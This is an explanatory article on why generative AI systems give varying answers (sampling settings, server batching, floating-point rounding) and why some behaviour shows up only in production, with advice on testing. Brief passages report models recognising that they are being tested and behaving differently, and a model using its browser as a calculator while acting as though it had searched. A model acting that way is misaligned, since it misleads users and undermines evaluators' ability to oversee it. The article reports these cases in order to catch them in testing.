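# Why generative AI systems behave unpredictably and why some behaviour appears only at production volume

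## How a generative model produces an answer and where unpredictability enters

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, code or other content on request. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, the most familiar kind, run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from very large amounts of text how writing tends to continue. Unlike most ordinary software, generative systems often return different results for the same input. Some of their behaviour also appears only in production, the live service with real users and requests, after testing has shown no sign of it. An evaluation, the usual form of test, runs the system on a fixed set of inputs and scores the outputs by a rule. It may use a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, while a popular service can handle millions of requests a day.

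Some of the variation is deliberate, and it comes from the way a model writes.

### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, gives four characters, or three quarters of an English word, as a rule of thumb for the length of one. The model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text so far and starting over. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

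pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice of the next token more random.

In a simplified example, a shop's AI assistant must answer whether a customer can return a lamp, and only three tokens could come first: "Yes" with a score of 2, "Usually" with 1 and "No" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps and changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (these sum to 1.01 because of rounding).

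The model then has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Yes". Sampling draws a token at random, weighted by probability, so about one customer in eleven would read an answer that begins with "No". *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, explains that software usually treats a temperature of exactly zero as a request for greedy decoding, because applying it literally would mean dividing by zero.

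Another setting, top-p, shortens the list before the draw. The software ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps only as many from the top as it needs for their probabilities to total at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. If p is 0.9, the software keeps "Yes" and "Usually", whose probabilities total 0.91, and drops "No".

| Setting | "Yes" | "Usually" | "No" | Chance that two runs agree |
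|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 39% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 51% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 61% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 77% |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last column squares each probability and adds the results.

Models sample mostly because text reads badly when they always choose the most likely words. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p under the name "nucleus sampling", compared machine text with human text. Text that always followed the most likely words was more probable and less varied than human writing. Sampling from the full list produced text that was less probable than human writing and lower in quality. Top-p was a compromise between the two.

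Sampling takes its random draws from a pseudo-random number generator rather than a physical process. The generator is an algorithm that produces an irregular-looking sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. In the lamp example, a draw below 0.67 gives "Yes", a draw from there up to 0.91 gives "Usually", and anything higher gives "No". The same seed yields the same draws, so sampling is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal reason that two copies of a model with the same weights, text, computed probabilities and generator state must choose the same first token, so the copies also enter the second step in matching states, and so on to the end of the answer.

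Setting a seed does not guarantee the same answer from a commercial service. OpenAI describes the results as "(mostly)" deterministic, and Microsoft offers a "best effort" without a guarantee. One reason is that the model's probabilities can shift slightly from run to run with the load on the server, which is also why answers can vary at temperature zero. Some services do not let customers change the sampling settings, so testers have to accept the provider's. OpenRouter (2026), a company that passes requests on to many firms' models, lists temperature and top-p among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message from a model that accepts only the default temperature of 1.

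Small chances of a difference add up over a long answer. Suppose that each token has a 99.9% chance of matching the corresponding token in an earlier run, provided everything before it matched. A 100-token reply would then be identical about 90% of the time. A 1,000-token reply, about 750 words, would be identical about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000), and a 5,000-token reply less than 1% of the time.

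But outputs that don't match exactly can still give the same answer. In *Forking Fast* (2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues took the written reasoning of two small models on 100 multiple-choice questions and had the model continue from successive points in it, hundreds of times each. With enough repeats, the mix of final answers was nearly steady along most of the text and changed sharply only at a few "forking points", sometimes after a single token. Much of the variation seen with fewer repeats was noise from the small sample. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which first proposed the idea, found some forking points at space characters in the output of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. So the 37% figure is right for exact wording but makes the substance of answers look far less stable than it is, at least on questions with a handful of possible answers. It is not yet known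 whether the pattern holds for long, open-ended work.

### What counts as the same request

Two people who type the same sentence into an assistant probably send the model different inputs. The model receives one long text, and the user's message may be a small part of it. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes before the message. The software may also add earlier turns of the conversation, notes from a memory feature, documents found by search, a list of available tools and the results those tools have returned. A change to any of this changes the scores, even at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a repeat under these conditions is not really a repeat, because the model never received the same call twice.

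The model behind a name can also change while the name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update on November 24 to "chat-latest", a label that points to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and states that the company will keep updating the model behind it. A tester who ran the same evaluation against that label on November 23 and November 25 would have tested two different models.

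These effects matter more for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent writes text, the surrounding software carries it out as an action, and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next step. An unusual word in a chat may have no further effect, but in an agent a difference of a few tokens can change the action. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, a customer-service agent handling a refund dispute can write a command either to look up the order or to escalate the case to a human. Only the lookup adds an order record to the model's next input, so the choice affects every later step.

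*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software repairs and found that runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, the same agent attempted the same repair twice at temperature zero, and the two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then looked inside one particular file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second looked through a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Greedy decoding delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. For one agent, the median position of the first difference moved from the 5th token at temperature 1 to the 56th at temperature zero.

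Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest that most differences like the one between "search" and "check" have little effect on what follows. But an agent's run contains many such differences, and each one that changes an action also changes the input the agent receives next.

### Variation and surprise

Everything so far concerns nondeterminism, where repeated runs with the same input and settings give different outputs, or the input differs in a way the user cannot see. When people call AI "unpredictable", they often mean that nobody can say beforehand how the system will respond to a new kind of request. A system can have either property without the other.

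The lamp assistant's answers vary constantly at temperature 1, but the shop could forecast the overall pattern well. Out of 10,000 customers who ask the same question, about 900 will get an answer starting with "No". If the same assistant used greedy decoding on a machine that computes everything in exactly the same way each time, it would always answer "Yes" to that question. But nobody would know how it answers a customer who asks in Portuguese or pastes in half a receipt until someone tried it. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of only 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A perfectly repeatable system can therefore still surprise its makers when it receives new inputs, and fixing the seed doesn't prevent this.

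*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), is the classic statement of the problem. A model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers can therefore work out the gain before paying for the training, which made large models attractive to investors. Particular abilities don't follow such a curve. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, versions with under 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy was 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a given day. Each task is a small part of what a model does, so performance on it can change abruptly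 while the average improves smoothly.

Ganguli and colleagues' other argument bears more directly on testing. Because a model accepts any input, a whole area of competence can go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had adapted GPT-3 for storytelling, and players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues also gave a language model short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked which of them would reoffend, a use they opposed. Although nobody had set out to build that ability, the largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, and it showed similar racial bias. In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak reports that Dario Amodei, one of Ganguli's co-authors, said more bluntly that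 some of what a model can do emerges only after a million people have used it.

Four years later, that claim needs qualifying. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used conversations with an earlier model to estimate how often a newer OpenAI model would misbehave in 20 specified ways. They fixed these estimates before they saw the newer model's production figures. Across that model and two earlier ones, which they analysed retrospectively, most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the production rate. Specific behaviours are therefore partly predictable if the forecaster has identified the behaviour in advance and has a good sample of what users will ask.

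### Why a test can miss what production shows

When a behaviour appears in production but not in earlier test results, it may have been too rare to show up in the number of tests run, the tests may have lacked the conditions that trigger it, or it may have occurred during testing without anyone measuring it. Running more of the same tests helps only if the behaviour was too rare.

Sampling alone can make a behaviour rare. An answer that needs five unlikely tokens in a row, each with a 10% chance, will appear about once in 100,000 runs of the same prompt. A top-p setting of 0.95 may not remove it, because a 10% token can easily survive the trimming at each step. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour by drawing 50 million short responses from a small model for each of 20 fixed prompts and searching them for seven simple features, such as a swear word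 or a Chinese character. The cases they kept for study ranged in frequency from one response in ten to one in 100,000. A tester who ran a prompt 1,000 times would almost certainly miss a one-in-100,000 feature, while a service that received the prompt a million times could expect it about ten times. Williams and colleagues point out that even a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

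Repeating an evaluation does not add conditions that it lacks. If a failure depends on a long conversation, a broken tool or a subject that no test prompt touches, its rate in the evaluation may be zero. Williams and colleagues argue that conventional evaluations are prone to this problem because the prompts cover too narrow a range of uses, and developers often write or select them for their difficulty, so they do not resemble ordinary traffic. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so an evaluation can miss failures that occur only when the use appears real.

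Some misbehaviour appears in test records without being labelled. A grader, the program or person that marks outputs as acceptable or not, checks for the faults on its list. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had carried out a search, which OpenAI came to call "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues later found that an automated review of simulated conversations for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour would have caught it before release. The behaviour was not especially rare. They measured about 35 cases per 100,000 production conversations with a later model, GPT-5.4, so 10,000 ordinary conversations would contain three or four, and a grader with no category for the behaviour could have passed them all.

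## Finding out why identical requests get different answers

Apparently identical requests can get different answers for four reasons. The input may have changed without anyone noticing, the software may have randomly drawn different tokens, the server may have processed each request alongside a different set of other requests, or the two requests may have reached different machines. Checking in this order saves effort because the early checks are easy and the later results are hard to interpret until the earlier causes have been ruled out.

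| Step | What the tester does | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Match the input | Records everything the model received and resends exactly that | Changed instructions, search results, tool outputs or model version |
| Remove sampling | Asks for greedy decoding | Random draws |
| Fix the batch | Runs the request alone, or with the same companions each time | Other users' requests |
| Compare set-ups | Changes the chip, the number format or the provider, one at a time | Differences between machines and their software |

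### Matching the input and removing the random draws

The first check requires a log of the full text that reached the model, since even the current time in a system prompt makes two inputs different. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the assembled input, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of tools, and replaying it. With an agent, the tester also has to freeze what the tools return, because a live database can return different results for the same query. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using snapshots or recorded tool outputs.

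The second check is to ask for greedy decoding, but customers of many recent models cannot do this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a setting that keeps only the k most probable tokens), and some values produce an error. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that any value other than the default produces an error, as with Opus 4.7. OpenRouter lists the same settings as ignored for Opus 4.7, so it presumably removes them before passing on a request. A customer who asks for temperature zero through such a go-between gets an ordinary sampled answer and no warning.

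The same problem can occur without an intermediary. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for these settings, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Google tells developers to remove them, and the software developer Schmalbach reports that, according to Google's guide, future generations of models will return an error. An error is better for testers, because without one, old code that sets the temperature to zero will keep running with no sign that the setting is ignored. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini already returns an error for any temperature except 1, according to the forum thread *GPT-5 models*.

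Seeds are no more dependable. Like OpenAI and Microsoft, Google does not guarantee the same output for a fixed seed, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. In a 2025 forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer found that one of OpenAI's two text interfaces, Responses, had no seed setting and that the other, Chat Completions, marked it as deprecated.

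Even when a service accepts a temperature of zero, some variation can remain. The documentation of Anthropic's programming kit, *Method*, warns that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". To find out why, a tester generally needs to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a private server. A tester limited to a commercial service with fixed settings can measure only the combined variation, by repeating the request.

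### Why the order of addition matters

If the input matches and the model always takes the most probable token, the remaining suspect is the arithmetic. Neural networks do their sums in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that says how large the number is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format has room only for 1,250. Every addition can lose a little in this way, and how much it loses depends on the total so far. The order of the additions therefore affects the result:

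(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a one followed by twenty zeros. The usual format keeps about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves it unchanged, and then subtracting 1e20 gives zero. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. The order of addition also matters with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers between −1 and 1 whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

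Even with rounding, adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same total, so something must be changing the order between runs.

The older explanation is parallel computing. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, works on many parts of a sum at once. If it adds each part to the total as soon as that part is ready, the order of addition can differ each time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) still gives a version of this explanation, in which the scheduling of parallel threads can change the order of the computations.

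Thinking Machines Lab tested the idea by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times. The chip worked in parallel and in floating point, and every result was identical down to the last bit. Some programs add numbers in the order they arrive, but a language model normally doesn't do this when it turns text into scores, because programmers have found ways to fix the order with almost no loss of speed. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore produce the same outputs. The set of requests changes from one moment to the next, and no single customer controls it.

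### From server load to a different text

Servers process requests in batches because it is much faster than processing them one by one. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.

When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can do a whole sum for one request. When the batch is small, this would leave most cores idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the subtotals. For the same request, a busy server might compute ((a + b) + c) + d and a quiet one (a + b) + (c + d), so the last digits of the scores can differ. No text passes between users, but the result for one request depends on how many others share its batch, which means the computation lacks batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab points out that this applies to any kind of processor, including ordinary CPUs.

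A last-digit change usually doesn't affect which token is chosen. In the lamp example, "Yes" scored 2 and "Usually" scored 1, and rounding will not close a gap that large. If the scores were 2.001 and 2.000, though, a small change could give "Usually" the higher score. Greedy decoding would then choose "Usually", and the model would continue the answer from that token.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) counted how often such token flips occur in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They ran fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with half a billion parameters, once alone, again alone as a control, and then in a batch of 32. The control produced no flips, which is further evidence against the idea that threads finish in a random order. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were steps where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each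 other, and only 4.3% of steps were that close.

At a rate of 0.19% per token, flips are rare, but a single flip can change everything after it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a version of the model answer 256 school maths problems, running each problem both alone and in a batch of 32. The answers were about 120 tokens long, and more than half of them differed between the two runs. That test used a number format that rounds more coarsely, which makes flips more common.

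Thinking Machines Lab's main experiment used a far larger model, Qwen3-235B. The lab gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run and ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". At token 103, 992 runs went on to "Queens, New York" and 8 to "New York City". By the end there were 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. Nearly all of this variety arose after token 103, since only eight runs had diverged from the rest at that point.

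The team then replaced the parts of the software that add numbers in a batch-dependent order, and all 1,000 runs gave the same text.

### What batch-invariant software has to fix

Three operations in the model involve long sums: a step that rescales numbers, matrix multiplication, and attention, in which the model draws on earlier tokens. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used the same method for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than the standard library.

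Attention is harder because the text keeps growing. Suppose the model has to sum over 1,000 earlier positions. The usual software divides them evenly into as many pieces as will keep the chip busy, which might be four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number at another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of a piece, so 1,000 positions become three pieces of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load.

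Caching can also change the order of addition. A server stores intermediate results for text it has processed, and may reuse them when another request starts with the same text. Some software sums over the stored part and the new part separately. With blocks of 32 positions, 80 stored positions take three blocks and 48 new ones take two, while the same 128 positions processed together take four. A prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on whether its opening was already in the cache. Thinking Machines Lab's version avoids this by putting the new results into the same layout as the stored ones before summing. A tester without such software should empty the cache before each run, as well as keeping the batch the same. Caches that store complete answers make repeated requests match, but only because the model doesn't run again.

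Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a last-digit change can send a token to a different expert, which changes the result by much more than a last digit. Some systems also limit how many tokens from one batch an expert can process, so tokens from another user's request can displace a token from its expert. Hydari and Iqbal list such load effects among the causes that a seed usually cannot remove in a managed service. Repeatability is still possible with these models. Qwen3-235B, the mixture-of-experts model in the Feynman experiment, produced 1,000 identical texts with batch-invariant software.

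Thinking Machines Lab measured how much batch-invariant software slowed down a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. On one GPU, the standard software generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. The team had made little effort to optimise the code, so the slowdown could probably be reduced.

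To check for a batch effect on a private server, the tester runs the request alone several times, then again while the server handles other traffic. If the answers match when the request runs alone and differ under load, the batch is responsible. Matching answers under load are less conclusive, because the effect can depend on text length and batch size. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, texts of 512 tokens showed no batch effect at any of the three batch sizes they tried, so a tester who used only that length would have missed the problem. Texts of 384 tokens showed no effect in a batch of 32, but in a batch of 16 the gap between the top two scores changed at 54% of steps. The sizes that showed no effect happened to suit the particular software library and chip used.

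### Small shifts in probability

The top token's lead is usually too large for another token to overtake it, but the probabilities still change. Fu and colleagues measured these changes by running ten questions from a standard knowledge test in batches of 2 to 16, alongside other questions drawn at random from the same test. They repeated each configuration 50 times, with four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, including one from Huawei.

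Fu and colleagues took the ten most probable tokens at each step and subtracted each token's lowest probability in the 50 runs from its highest. The difference was under 0.01% in about 90% of cases and reached 5% in roughly 1%. Nearly all the variation was in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, although the scores of tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 varied just as much.

Under the softmax formula, with only two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.001. Small differences in the arithmetic therefore affect the answer mainly where the leading tokens have similar probabilities.

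A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because server load can slightly change the token probabilities. In the lamp example at temperature 1, any random draw below 0.67 produces "Yes". If a busier server moves that boundary to 0.66, a draw of 0.665 produces "Usually" instead, even though the seed and the draw are the same. This shift would change the first token for about one seed in a hundred. Without a fixed seed, nobody would notice it, because the ordinary randomness of sampling is much larger.

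The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities varied more in larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical size of the disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64, and that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics. The studies' designs may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of equal length and compared each batch with a run alone, while Fu and colleagues surrounded each question with others of varying length, and a larger batch allows more combinations of lengths.

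If the service reports the probabilities of the leading tokens, testers can use these results to investigate why two greedy runs differ. They can find the first token at which the runs differ and compare the probabilities of the leading tokens there. If the top two were almost tied, rounding is enough to explain the difference. If one run chose a token with a tenth of the top token's probability, the input probably changed or sampling was still on. In the maths test, half of the flips occurred where the top token was at most 1.13 times as probable as the second, and none occurred where it was more than 2.4 times as probable. These figures come from one small model and will differ for others.

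### Comparing number formats, chips and providers

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested nine factors. The number format changed the typical disturbance by a factor of thousands, while none of the other eight, such as the position in the text and the model's confidence, changed it by more than about 40%. Bfloat16, a common format for running language models, uses 7 bits for the digits of a number, float16 uses 10 and float32 uses 23. Each extra bit halves the gap between neighbouring numbers, so the gaps in bfloat16 should be 2³ = 8 times as large as in float16, and those in float16 should be 2¹³ = 8,192 times as large as in float32. The smallest measured disturbances had exactly these ratios.

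| Number format | Bits for the digits | Token flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0 |

Switching to float32 is therefore a quick way to test whether rounding is causing the variation. If the variation disappears, rounding is almost certainly the cause. Float32 needs about twice the memory and computing power. Rare flips also remain possible, even though none occurred in 32,640 steps.

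The type of chip mattered less. Typical disturbances were nearly the same on two generations of Nvidia chips, although the largest was 0.086 on one generation and 0.133 on the other. Fu and colleagues found almost the same amount of variation on all four chips they tested. Two chips can show the same amount of variation and still give different answers, because the order in which numbers are added depends on the chip and the software version. On Apple hardware, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no batch effect for the same operation at the same sizes. So the effect comes from choices in the software rather than from floating-point numbers themselves.

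Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, each with its own chips, number format, batching and caching. They may also use different default settings or put the user's message into a different template, which would fail the first check. Fu and colleagues mention a method for detecting when a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper or less precise version, by comparing its outputs over many queries, though we can't infer from this how often providers do so.

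Before comparing providers, a tester needs to run the same prompt several times with each one. Two runs of the Feynman prompt on the same server would usually have differed, so a single mismatch between two providers doesn't show that they differ. If each provider's answers vary only a little, but the two sets are consistently different from each other, the tester has found a real difference and can start investigating precision and templates.

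### Training a model to resist flips

Batch-invariant software slows down every request, so Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead. Their idea was to train it to have fewer near-ties, by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

L_CE is the usual measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the model's highest and second-highest scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gap between the two scores is at least m. The value of m is twice the size that 99.9% of the measured disturbances stayed below, because in the worst case a disturbance of that size lowers the top score and raises the second by the same amount.

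The penalty applies to the two tokens the model ranks highest, even if neither is correct. An earlier version rewarded a gap between the correct token and its best competitor, but this made things worse by creating new near-ties. Where the correct token had ranked third or seventh, training raised its score until it nearly matched the top token's.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the final version with the same half-billion-parameter model after ordinary training on the same maths problems. The number of steps at which the batch changed the token fell from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between running alone and running in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1% on the full test of 1,319 problems. The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, and a model trained on maths was no more stable when it wrote code.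 The method also failed on some model families, and they could not identify why. They trained no model above about half a billion parameters.

More than a third of the answers still differed, so this is not a substitute for batch-invariant software for anyone who needs identical answers. Recomputing only the risky tokens looks more promising. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe MarginGate, a system that repeats a step deterministically only if the top two scores are close. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it restored identical answers while rechecking 18.6% of the steps.

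### When repeatability is worth paying for

"Repeatable" can mean several things, most of them easier to achieve than identical text. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish bitwise determinism, where every run gives the same output to the last bit, from distributional reproducibility, where individual answers vary but their frequencies stay the same. Semantic stability is looser still and requires only that the meaning or outcome stays the same. For example, a shop's assistant can word the returns policy in ten different ways without causing a problem, as long as all ten state the same policy.

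Joshi and colleagues oppose making bitwise determinism the default, but still consider it very valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. A developer who can reproduce a failure reliably can change one thing at a time until it stops. A regression test reruns old inputs after an update to check for breakage, and if the same input otherwise always gives the same output, any difference must come from the update. In an audit, an investigator can check that a recorded input produces the recorded output. Noise from the server can also change benchmark scores, so researchers comparing two nearly equal models have a reason to remove it.

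These benefits depend on where the deterministic software runs. If a company uses it only for testing, replaying a request that a customer complained about may produce a different answer from the one the customer saw. Testing one request at a time can also miss faults that depend on the batch, such as a bug in Claude's token selection that appeared only at certain batch sizes. For an ordinary chat service, though, 60% more computing time is hard to justify just to give two customers the same answer.

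Thinking Machines Lab sees another use for determinism in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and training strengthens the successful attempts. The usual method assumes that the model making the attempts is exactly the model in training, but small numerical differences between the software that runs the model and the software that trains it break that assumption. In the lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for the mismatch. Training ran smoothly with either bitwise identical results or a standard statistical correction.

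The main objection to deterministic output is that it hides the other answers a model was likely to give. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model represents a distribution of possible answers, and that evaluating one deterministic answer per prompt underestimates both what the model can do and how easily it fails. They report that some dangerous outputs appeared only when they sampled repeatedly and varied the prompts. They also warn that determinism helps attackers, because a trick that works once will then work every time.

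If the shop tests its lamp assistant with greedy decoding and then runs it at temperature 1, about 9% of customers will get an answer beginning with "No" that never appeared in the tests. Testers therefore need to use the same settings as production and run each prompt more than once.

This is a strong argument against relying on greedy decoding but a much weaker one against batch-invariant software, which doesn't require greedy decoding. A tester can sample 1,000 answers with 1,000 different seeds, see how they vary and still reproduce any one exactly. Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and the variety they value comes from the sampling.

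Numerical noise is a poor guide to a model's other likely answers. In the Feynman experiment, rounding could change token 103 only if the two candidates had nearly equal probabilities. Sampling would therefore have produced both often, but the variation in server load produced one 992 times and the other 8 times.

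## Listing what production contains that a test does not

Repeating an evaluation cannot add conditions that it lacks, so the tester has to list the differences between production and the test environment and build a test for each one that could affect the system's behaviour.

A good way to start the list is to describe the live system in full. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks keep a record for every agent they deploy. The record covers the model and its version, the harness (the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory), the tools, the credentials, the hosting and the date. If several agents work together, it also covers how they communicate and what each may do on another's behalf. A tester can fill in the record for both the test environment and production, then list every line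 that differs. For example, an agent that can only read data in a sandbox carries less risk than the same agent with production credentials.

Such a record doesn't describe the users. For that, the tester needs logs from the service, or from a similar one if the product is new. The table lists common differences between testing and production, with a test for each.

| Difference | Usual test | Test to add |
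|---|---|---|
| Wording | One tidy version of each request | The same request in many equivalent forms |
| Language | Mostly English | Requests written by speakers of each language |
| Conversation length | One message | The same request after 10, 50 and 100 messages |
| Stored memory | Empty | Correct, outdated and irrelevant notes |
| Resumed sessions | Every session is new | A saved session, reopened after a delay or an update |
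| Tool results | Fast, complete and always the same | Errors, delays, new formats and changed facts |
| Model version | The version on the day of the test | The same small set of requests every day |
| Users | Fixed messages | People who read the reply and try again |
| Other agents | One agent alone | Many agents working on the same data |

One difference is hard to remove: the model may recognise that it is in a test (evaluation awareness).

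### The same request in other words

A perturbation test gives the system one request in many equivalent forms and keeps everything else fixed. The shop from the earlier examples could ask its assistant questions such as "Can I return this lamp?" and "want to send this lamp back, is that ok", which have the same correct answer. Because sampling also changes the answers, the tester runs each version several times and checks whether answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

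Early results suggested that wording had a large effect. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. They measured the "spread", the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points.

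Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from crude scoring. Many evaluations compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, or search its answer for an exact string. If a new wording leads the model to give the right answer in an unexpected form, these methods mark it wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers with both the older methods and a model grader. For Gemma-2, a small Google model, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates on a set of school science questions was 28 points with the older scoring and half a point with the model grader. On maths problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the model grader.

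But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. A customer can therefore get a wrong answer to a question that the model would have answered correctly if it had been phrased differently.

Model graders are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared graders' verdicts under their original instructions and four rewritten versions, and found low agreement. Human annotators rated the versions' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning. A tester should still reword the grader's instructions as well as the users' requests.

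Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 more recent models, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They wrote five versions of every task, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce, and divided the accuracy on these by the accuracy on the originals. On τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk, most leading models lost very little accuracy. On GAIA, research questions that require browsing and other tools, several dropped sharply. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage at the help desk because only a few sequences of actions make sense there. GAIA also scores answers by matching them to a reference, so Hua and colleagues' objection might explain part of the drop.

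*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two problems they would deal with first, such as rain falling on an unframed watercolour or on a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 of these questions did not reliably change how often the models put the living creature first.

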